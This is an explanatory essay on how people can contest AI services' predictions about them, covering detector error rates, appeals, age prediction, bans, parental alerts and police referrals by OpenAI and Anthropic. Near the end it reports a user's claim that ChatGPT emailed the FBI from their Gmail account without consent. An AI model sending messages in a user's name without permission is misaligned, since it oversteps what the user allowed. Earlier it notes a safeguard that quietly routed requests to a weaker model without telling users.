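# How AI agents can leave people a way to prove predictions about them wrong

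## What is an exit from a prediction?

Banks, employers, courts and online services use statistical models to predict what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay, an applicant will do the job well, or a defendant will come back for trial. They act on the prediction, often before the person has done anything. Companies that run AI assistants now do the same with their users. Some of these predictions are wrong, and the action that follows can hide the error, because a person who has lost access to a service cannot show how they would have used it.

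An exit is any way for a person to show that a prediction about them is wrong and have the resulting action reversed. Exits are meant to undo wrongful restrictions, meaning refusals, limits or reports that affect someone who would not have done what the model predicted.

Suppose an AI assistant has 100,000 users, and its operator runs a detector that scores every account for likely misuse, such as writing malware, running scams or planning an attack. If an account's score passes a cutoff, the assistant can refuse a request, and the operator can limit the account or report its owner to someone else, such as a parent or the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar system, in which classifiers and reasoning models flag accounts and trained staff read the flagged activity in context. OpenAI may then ban users, notify parents or refer cases to the police,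 and it has an appeals process.

### Prediction, action and outcome

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates what people tend to call "the decision" into a prediction, an assessment and a decision. A prediction is a model's estimate of the outcome Y for a person given their record X, written R(X) = E[Y | X]. For the assistant, X would be the messages, the payment details and the age of the account. An assessment turns the prediction into a category, usually with a cutoff t, so that everyone with R(X) > t counts as high risk. A decision is the action someone then takes. For one user, the score might be 0.31, the label "likely misuse", the action a suspension, and the outcome whether that user ever writes malware with the assistant.

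Each part can fail even when the others are sound. A score of 0.31 may be accurate, meaning that 31 of every 100 accounts with such a record would misuse the service, but suspending all 100 would still suspend 69 people who would not. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish a decision that misjudges the person from one that misjudges what the person's record supports. The score also doesn't determine the action. The operator could respond to 0.31 with a warning, a question, a refusal or a call to the police, and these would affect an innocent user differently.

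The action also limits what anyone can learn afterwards. Raji and colleagues write Y(d) for the outcome that would follow decision d. Each person gets only one decision, so only one of these outcomes can be observed. Once the operator suspends an account, nobody can see what its owner would have done with it. The data therefore include outcomes only for the people the system accepted, a gap researchers call selective labels.

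### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose 1% of the assistant's users would misuse it, and the detector flags 90% of them and 2% of everyone else.

| | Would misuse | Would not misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,880 people flagged, 1,980 are innocent, so only 31% of flags are right, even though the detector classifies 97.9% of users correctly. This is because the detector wrongly flags 2% of the 99,000 innocent users, which is more than twice as many people as the 90% it catches of the 1,000 misusers. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when misuse is rare, since a detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of users.

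Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out the general rule for tools that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. The share of flags that are right depends on two numbers. One is the base rate π, the share of people who would do the thing. The other is the likelihood ratio LR, which is the chance of a flag for a real case divided by the chance of a flag for an innocent one:

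share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

For the assistant, LR is 0.90 / 0.02 = 45 and (1 − π) / π is 99, so the share of flags that are right is 1 / (1 + 99/45), or 31%. If only one user in 1,000 would misuse the assistant, the same detector would be right about 4% of the time. At a 1% base rate, LR must be 99 for half of the flags to be right. To achieve that, the operator would have to cut wrongful flags from 2% of innocent users to about 0.9% while still catching nine misusers in ten. For 90% of flags to be right, LR must be 891. Pollanen estimates that existing pretrial tools have ratios between 2 and 6.

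Rescaling the scores does not help. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at each matching cutoff. A stricter cutoff may raise the ratio, but it lets more real misusers through.

Some people are also wrongly flagged more often than others. In one of Pollanen's worked examples, two groups offend at the same 3% rate and the tool catches 62.4% of offenders in both. But innocent members of the more heavily policed group have more risk markers on file, so only 11% of flags in that group are correct, compared with 64% in the other. A crime novelist or a security researcher would face a similar problem with the assistant, because their ordinary work fills the record with the signals the detector uses.

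The flag is still useful. A flagged user is about 31 times more likely to misuse the assistant than a user picked at random, which is a fair reason to look more closely but not to treat the person as guilty. Real systems can have error rates of this order. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle, software that monitors what pupils write on school accounts, raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework.

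### Four kinds of exit

The simplest way to find out whether a prediction about someone is wrong is to let them carry on. Exploration means accepting some cases that a system would otherwise reject, in order to learn how they turn out. The operator might leave 200 of the 2,880 flagged accounts with full access, watch them, and count how many misuse the service. Users only have to use the service as usual, but the operator has to accept that about 60 of the 200 will probably misuse it. Prediction models do not explore by default. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of how firms screen job applicants, explains that ordinary models rely only on existing data and give no weight to what could be learned from a surprising choice. The study's exploring rule favours applicants whose outcomes the model predicts with less certainty. Flagged users cannot apply to be included in exploration, and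 whether they are chosen is a matter of luck.

Recourse is a change a person can make that leads to a better decision next time. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) defines it as a person's ability to alter a model's prediction, and *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) adds that the person must both understand the decision and be able to act on it. A flagged user of the assistant might verify their identity, supply proof of a research post, or switch off a script whose traffic resembled an attack. The operator must build a model that responds to such changes and must tell people which ones count.

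That last duty is awkward in misuse detection. In *Prediction Without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) argue that lending and hiring models should respond to what people do, but that content moderation should use fixed predictions, which no action available to the person can change, so that malicious users cannot evade detection by altering their features. Advice on how to look harmless would reach the 900 misusers as well as the 1,980 innocent people. Recourse is therefore safest when the change is easy for an honest user to make and hard for a dishonest one to fake.

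Contestation is a challenge to a past decision on the ground that it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as cooperative, because the person accepts the decision as sound and works around it, and contestation as adversarial, because the person believes there was an error and the institution may have reasons not to want it found. The person has to give grounds for the challenge, and the operator has to provide a reviewer with the authority to reverse the action. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn the decision. For example, if an operator suspends a novelist's account over questions about poisons, the novelist could submit the chapter the questions were for. The chapter might not be enough to overturn the suspension, but it should be enough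 to start a review.

The remaining exit is to wait. A second-chance policy limits how long, or how heavily, a past judgement counts against a person. When a flag lapses, the person regains the access they need to prove the prediction wrong, though the lapse itself doesn't prove it wrong. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* gives an example from criminal justice. If a model uses age and criminal history, defendants should be able to change its prediction by clearing their history, since otherwise some would be predicted to reoffend because of their age alone. Online, people have long given themselves a second chance by opening a new account. OpenAI tries to prevent this after a ban by also banning the user's other accounts and taking steps to stop new ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists past violations among the factors in later enforcement, but doesn't give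 a date when they stop counting.

### Refusing, limiting and reporting

How much a person needs an exit depends on the action. A refusal is usually visible at once and easy to undo, since the user can rephrase the request, explain its purpose or look elsewhere. But the user can't tell why the assistant refused, because it may use the same words whether the cause was the request itself or the account's score. Partial refusals are harder to notice. In some discussions of violence, OpenAI aims to answer but leave out detailed operational instructions, and a user who doesn't know the subject may never notice the omission.

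Restricted access lasts longer. Users may not notice a quiet limit on features or search visibility as they would a full ban. The operator can quickly restore an account, but not the weeks of work its owner lost in the meantime. Sometimes the restriction destroys the evidence that would lift it. Lurye describes pupils in a Lawrence photography class whom the school called in because Gaggle had flagged their pictures as nudity. By then the photos had automatically disappeared from the pupils' online storage, and they could show that the alarm was false only because some had backup copies on their own devices.

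Escalation, which means passing a prediction about a person to someone else, is the least visible of these actions and the hardest to reverse. The person may learn of it only when the recipient acts, and the recipient follows its own rules. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with classmates, and Gaggle, her school's monitoring software, detected it. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Lurye reports that the girl was arrested before the morning was over and, according to her mother, spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother says the context showed that the joke was not a threat. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended, which may well be true but did not help the girl.

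CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues that a legal duty to report would push AI companies, out of caution, to send the police many referrals based on ambiguous signals. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that even trained mental health professionals find violence hard to predict, and that neither AI systems nor content moderators are clinicians. If the operator of the imaginary assistant reported everyone with a flag, the police would have to separate 1,980 innocent people from 900 others. OpenAI uses a much stricter standard, and refers cases to the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

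### What makes an exit real

An exit from a prediction is a route that a person knows about, can afford, and can use to change the result. An appeal form on a website is not an exit unless it meets all three conditions.

People need to know about a prediction before they can challenge it. The United Nations' principles on business and human rights, as reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 31*, require a grievance procedure to be known to the people it is for. OpenAI commits to less, saying only that it "may notify" the user with details and reasons after an enforcement action. Exploration is a partial exception, since it can clear people who never knew they were under suspicion. A second chance still depends on the user knowing about it, because a user who does not know that a limit will lapse may leave.

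Using an exit can take money and time, require people to give up some privacy, and expose them to risk. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, addresses some of this by requiring online platforms to accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Small requirements can still shut people out. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, asks banned users to log in with the banned account before they can open the appeal form, which is easy for most people but a serious obstacle for someone whose account has been stolen. OpenAI warns that misuse of its complaints process may itself lead to action, which could deter nervous but honest users as well as abusive ones.

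Many formal procedures offer an exit that cannot change the result. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways a challenge can fail: the person gets no reason, gets a reason but no evidence with which to test it, has evidence but no forum, has a forum with no standards for success, or wins and sees nothing corrected. Stewart also coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and challengers with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart thinks selection almost certainly explains this association, so it does not prove that access helps challengers win. In six disputes with online platforms, challengers had full access to the evidence but lost every time because Section 230, a US statute, shields platforms from liability.

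The result of a review must also depend on whether the prediction was correct. A review that restored every account on request would restore the misusers' accounts too. Suppose instead that reviewers look at all 2,880 flagged accounts with new evidence, and clear 90% of the innocent users and 10% of the misusers. The restricted group shrinks to 1,008 people, of whom 810, or 80%, would misuse the service.

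But that figure assumes that everyone gets a review. If only half of the 1,980 innocent users know that they can appeal, and only half of those are able to, the same reviewers free about 446 people and leave 1,534 restricted. Perfect reviewers would free 49 more, while telling every user about the appeal would free another 446, if the same share were able to use it. Published totals rarely show which of these obstacles matters most. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. That is roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, which is equally consistent with most banned users being guilty and with most innocent users never finding the form.

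## Which AI services already act on predictions about their users?

OpenAI and Anthropic both make predictions about their assistants' users and adjust the service accordingly. OpenAI estimates whether the owner of a ChatGPT account is under 18. Both companies look for signs of misuse, and both have reported users to the police. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager can usually correct the error with a selfie, but OpenAI describes no procedure for withdrawing a report to the police.

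### Predicting a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day its owner is usually active, changes in usage over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, which sets out the current rules, adds the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gives. If the prediction changes, an account that OpenAI has treated as an adult's can later move to the teen version.

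The teen version keeps the account open but cuts back on graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, risky viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes OpenAI's 30 October announcement that it would give people whose recent chats show warning signs of violence less information that could be misused. OpenAI is working to apply the same limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. An adult wrongly predicted to be under 18 would then also get more limited answers about weapons.

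When OpenAI moves an account from the adult version of ChatGPT to the teen version, it notifies the owner by email and with a prompt in ChatGPT. The account settings also show which age category applies. An adult can move back by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company that checks identity. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. It then stops running age prediction on that account, so the person only has to prove their age once.

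In January OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. The current rules are narrower. Adults whom an updated prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, but everyone else has to check whether their account offers the option. In Italy, some users must verify within 60 days, or OpenAI disables their account until they do.

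ChatGPT's age-prediction model mistakes some adults for teens and some teens for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers have ended up in the teen version. Some of them object more to proving their age than to being misclassified, and one Reddit user threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that when OpenAI announced the plan in September 2025, it already called the system "a privacy compromise for adults", though a worthwhile one. Misclassified adults can verify their age to leave the teen version, but those who refuse stay restricted.

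The only public error rate is for minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI gives no matching figure for adults in either of its explanations of the system. It applies the teen version whenever it is unsure of a user's age, which reduces errors about minors but increases errors about adults. On a service with 500 million adult users, each percentage point of error would put five million adults in the teen version.

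### Restricting cybersecurity work

Users can prove their age with a passport, but no document shows what they intend to do with a piece of code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The request looks the same whether the user wants to repair the program or break into it.

OpenAI runs automated monitors for suspicious activity. Its *Cybersecurity checks* explains what happens to developers who use its most capable cybersecurity models through the API, the interface that lets other software call a model. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI revokes access to the model for seven days, and further requests return an error code. A developer who needs access sooner can contact support. If a developer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user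 concerned, after a human review and warnings. Without those identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation because of one person's requests. OpenAI says legitimate security work may occasionally set off the monitors. It expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic, but gives no error rate.

Security professionals can also ask for looser safeguards in advance. OpenAI's programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot in February 2026. In mid-2026, OpenAI offered approved users more precise safeguards on GPT-5.5 and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attack testing. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for teams that do authorised attack testing.

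Individual applicants for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and turn on stricter account security. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* gave 1 September 2026 as the start of the key requirement, but OpenAI's current rules gave existing individual users until 1 October. Under the stricter security, a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good. Meeting all the conditions does not guarantee approval.

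Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the newest models, Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red approval does, and individuals cannot apply for it. An independent researcher can therefore prove who they are, buy the key, win Blue approval and still get the standard refusals on those models, while a company with Red approval does not. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. There is a case for its caution, because an identity check makes people easier to hold to account but is little help in predicting what they will do.

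The process can also fail people who qualify. If someone fails the identity check and remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. The person then faces the first problem on Stewart's list, a decision without a reason. OpenAI also admits that an error in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Blue users. It apologised and asked them to apply again under the current rules, but did not promise to restore their access.

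Anthropic lists its own Cyber Verification Program. In June 2026 it also released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, which few users were likely to read. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company apologised the day after the release. It kept the restriction but said that users would see every switch to the weaker model and that API users would get a reason for a refusal.

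### Ending a conversation

The mildest of these actions is ending a single chat. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to do this in its consumer apps, mainly as part of its research into whether AI systems have welfare that deserves protection. Claude may end a chat only when the user asks, or as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful exchange. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

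Once the conversation ends, the user cannot send new messages in it but can start another at once. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which preserves the work in a long exchange, or send feedback if the ending surprised them. Their other conversations are unaffected. Users don't have to prove anything or hand over personal data. Anthropic gives no error rate, but a wrong ending inconveniences the user so little that a formal appeal would be out of proportion.

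According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is working on something similar for ChatGPT, but for a different purpose. ChatGPT would step in automatically, including by ending the chat, when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. This prediction is about the person and may outlast the conversation. If ChatGPT also becomes more guarded because of warning signs in recent chats, starting a new chat may not restore normal answers.

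### Bans and appeals

Anthropic bans accounts for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms of service or signing up from a country it does not serve. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can appeal and can also delete their account or export their data, although the type of violation may limit what they can export. If Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can ask for a review. The company warns that replies are currently slower than normal.

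Anthropic publishes totals every six months, and they have changed sharply. The last column below is the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the company overturned. The figures come from Anthropic (2025) for the first period, Anthropic (2026) for the second and Anthropic's latest update for the third.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
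| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the second period and the third, bans rose almost eightfold and the reversal rate more than tripled. Anthropic may have banned people less accurately as it banned more of them. The reversal rate could also have risen because its reviewers became more lenient, or because more innocent users started to appeal. The last explanation looks a little weaker than the others, because appeals stayed at about 3.5% of bans. If 10.6% of all bans in 2026 were wrong, about 1.2 million accounts would be affected, but people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't.

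Anthropic can also look at identity-check records when it reviews an appeal. Under its rules, as reproduced in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, Persona holds the user's ID and selfie, and Anthropic does not copy or store the images.

OpenAI sends banned users an email with an appeal link, and offers a web form to anyone who cannot open the email. The form asks for account identifiers, any relevant context and, if the user thinks someone else got into the account, the dates and details of unauthorised charges. In April 2026 OpenAI said that it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome, but its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May, says only that it "may reassess" a decision. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a notice that had no appeal link and only suggested contacting the help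 centre. The account is unconfirmed, but it shows why users need a way to appeal that doesn't depend on the email.

OpenAI's figures do not allow the comparison that Anthropic's do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives numbers for government requests and child-safety reports, but no worldwide total for bans or appeals. The separate spreadsheets OpenAI files under EU law cover complaints, but they don't reliably show how many people lost access. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content.

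### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If OpenAI's system and its trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may alert the parents by email, text message and push notification. Parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI says it shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In a September 2025 plan reported by 404 Media, OpenAI said it would try to reach the parents of users under 18 who have suicidal thoughts and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

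OpenAI's description of these alerts mentions neither a warning to the teenager nor a way to correct a false alarm. A teenager flagged for writing a sad story would have to explain the mistake to a worried parent afterwards. Even an accurate alert could make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from a parent.

Adults get more control. They can name one trusted contact, who must accept the invitation within a week, and they can remove that contact later. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that if automated monitoring detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves. A small trained team reviews the case before any alert is sent. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI aims to complete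 the review in under an hour. The alert gives a general reason and no transcript. This design is better for someone the system has misread, because they chose the recipient and hear about the alert before it is sent. OpenAI does not appear to have published a false-alarm rate for either kind of alert.

### Reporting users to the authorities

Most reports by AI companies concern images of child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images, which identifies a file without predicting anything about the user. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for new material, which is more likely to make mistakes than matching is.

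Reports about future violence are far rarer and depend much more on judgement. OpenAI changed its practice after it failed to report a user in British Columbia to the police. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the user's account. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned the user. In February 2026, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, and then took her own life.

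OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that staff had not found the credible and imminent planning that a referral then required (O'Leary, 2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the leadership decided against it. The detector had worked, and the error lay in the assessment that followed. The ban also stopped OpenAI from seeing what the user did on that account, and the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

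OpenAI can now refer someone who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if there may still be a credible and imminent risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under these rules. But OpenAI had loosened the criteria several months before O'Leary's letter, and apparently did not apply them to the account it had already banned. After the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of its detection thresholds. In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The suit, filed in California, also accuses the company of not delivering the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times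 UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

A looser test will catch more dangerous people but also lead to more reports of harmless ones. Imagine that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts and that ten of the owners will attack someone. With a strict test, the reviewers might refer five of the ten and 45 other people, so 10% of referrals would be right. With a looser one, they might refer eight of the ten and 392 others, so 2% would be right. The police would learn of three more attackers, but they would also visit 347 more people who would have harmed no one. Many people would accept that tradeoff, but they would need the real numbers to judge it. OpenAI says it made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, but Bot Mutiny points out that it gives no breakdown.

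Some referrals to law enforcement have found people who were doing harm. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today story, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police went to see her. She had kept screenshots of his harassing and threatening messages. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation.

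Even so, the chats were imperfect evidence. The officer who read them saw only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. According to the South Korean report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), the man had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. The former girlfriend's screenshots confirmed the stalking and the threats. Because he was arrested, we can't know whether he would have killed her.

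Anthropic reports users too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two such referrals in six weeks, the Florida case and one involving an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive in San Francisco. Brinsa notes that the company has published no threshold for either referral.

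Wrongful referrals are harder to find. In September 2026 a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission (Hindustan Times, *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online*, 2026). If the claim is true, an AI agent made the report in the user's own name. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that referrals are accurate, because there may be no public record when police question a harmless person and leave. Victims' families, the press and the courts all learn when a company fails to report an attacker, so companies face much more pressure over missed reports than over wrongful ones.

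The table below compares what each exit demands of someone whom the company has misjudged.

| Action | Notice | Proof demanded | Privacy cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's teen version | Email and prompt when an adult account moves | Selfie, government ID or both | Persona holds the images for up to seven days | Short delay after verification |
| OpenAI API block over cybersecurity | Error code | None if the developer waits; otherwise a case to support | Low | Seven days, or less if support agrees |
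| Standard cybersecurity refusals (exit: Daybreak Blue) | Refusal or safety message | Identity check, paid plan and security key | High | No fixed deadline; approval uncertain |
| Claude ends a chat | Message in the chat | None | None | Immediate |
| Anthropic ban | Shown at login | Appeal form | Staff may view any ID records | No fixed deadline; replies currently slow |
| OpenAI ban | Email, though OpenAI promises only that it "may notify" | Account identifiers and context | Some billing details if the account was stolen | No fixed deadline |
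| Alert to parents | No advance warning described | No formal route; the teenager must explain | Parents learn of possible distress | After the alert |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Before the alert | None; staff review the case first | Contact learns the general reason | Review within about an hour |
| Police referral | No advance warning described | Whatever satisfies the police or a court | Police may read the user's messages | Up to the police and courts |

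## Why do wrong predictions about people go uncorrected?

A service usually finds out when it has trusted someone it shouldn't have, but not when it has wrongly refused someone. In the earlier example of an imaginary assistant with 100,000 users, the detector missed 100 misusers and flagged 1,980 innocent people, for a total of 2,080 mistakes. If the operator suspends all 2,880 flagged accounts, the 100 misusers still have access, so the operator may catch them when they run a scam or write malware. The 1,980 innocent users can no longer do anything on the service that would show the detector was wrong. Unless some of them appeal, the operator can discover at most the 100 mistakes in which it was too lenient, or about 5% of the total.

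This makes a stricter detector look better than it is. Suppose the operator lowers the cutoff, and the detector catches 50 of the 100 misusers it had missed but also flags another 2% of the innocent users. The operator sees its mistakes fall from 100 to 50, but wrongful restrictions double from 1,980 to 3,960, and none of them appear in the operator's figures.

Refusals, suspensions and jail hide the people whom someone wrongly distrusted, but some actions hide the opposite error. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff decide which calls to investigate. The data show whether a child later went into care only if staff investigated the call, so the hidden mistakes are the calls that staff wrongly chose not to investigate.

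### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court learns whether defendants come back to court if the judge releases them, but nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done.

The records can still look complete. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) used 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear in court, but only 0.01% of those denied bail did, usually because they had escaped or died. The defendants denied bail came to court because they were in jail, so these figures don't show that the people judges trusted least were the most reliable.

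Steging and Zbiegień trained models to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They tried five ways of handling defendants who were detained, since no one can know whether those defendants would have appeared. Each method relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the data.

| What the model's builders do with jailed defendants | What they have to assume |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | All of them would have come back |
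| Count each one as a failure to appear | None of them would have come back |
| Leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The records contain everything that influenced the judge, and everyone had some chance of release |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | The records measure similarity in a way that matters |

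The choice of assumption sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of model did. But on released defendants, whose outcomes were known, all the models scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Testing the models on these defendants therefore could not show which assumption was right, even though a defendant's predicted risk might depend on it.

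A standard statistical correction for missing outcomes gives extra weight to similar people whose outcomes are known. A released defendant who had only a 10% chance of release stands in for ten similar defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this depends on what they call the positivity assumption, that everyone has some chance of entering the data. The correction fails when some people have no chance of release, because nobody can stand in for them. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. The lasting rejection of a group also breaks the assumption, and is an extreme case of censoring, the statistical term for outcomes that are missing or only partly observed.

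De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling this gap with expert judgement. If a model of the hotline's decisions gives a call less than a 5% chance of investigation, their method records the staff's view that the child is safe as the outcome. This made little difference on the real hotline data from 83,311 referrals, partly because staff rarely agreed so firmly that a call needed no investigation. The method also assumes that experts who agree are right. If every judge wrongly distrusted the same kind of defendant, the method would add their shared mistake to the training data.

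### Testing a model with lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It works only if courts assign cases more or less at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 fail to return. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. A researcher can then compare a model with the strict judge as follows:

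1. Take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes the court knows.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the ten with the highest predicted risk, as if the model had jailed them.
4. Count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return.

If six of the ten removed defendants failed to return, 12 failures remain, and the model has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The researcher doesn't have to guess what a jailed person would have done, because the method only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known.

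*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to New York City, where the law tells judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. The paper sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer missed appearances. If the additional detentions had followed the algorithm's ranking, missed appearances would have fallen by 20.1%. Judges using the ranking could also have achieved the same 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group did.

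The algorithm would have chosen all the extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the stricter judges' choices came from that group, so they were jailing many low-risk people. A strict judge could not have discovered this from their own cases, because the evidence came from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

Contraction can't show how the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient group jailed would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues also report a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm jails about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances. That result is less certain because the simulation releases people whom judges had jailed and estimates their behaviour from similar defendants who went free. The results were broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what the records leave out,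 which makes the estimate more credible, but the behaviour itself was never observed.

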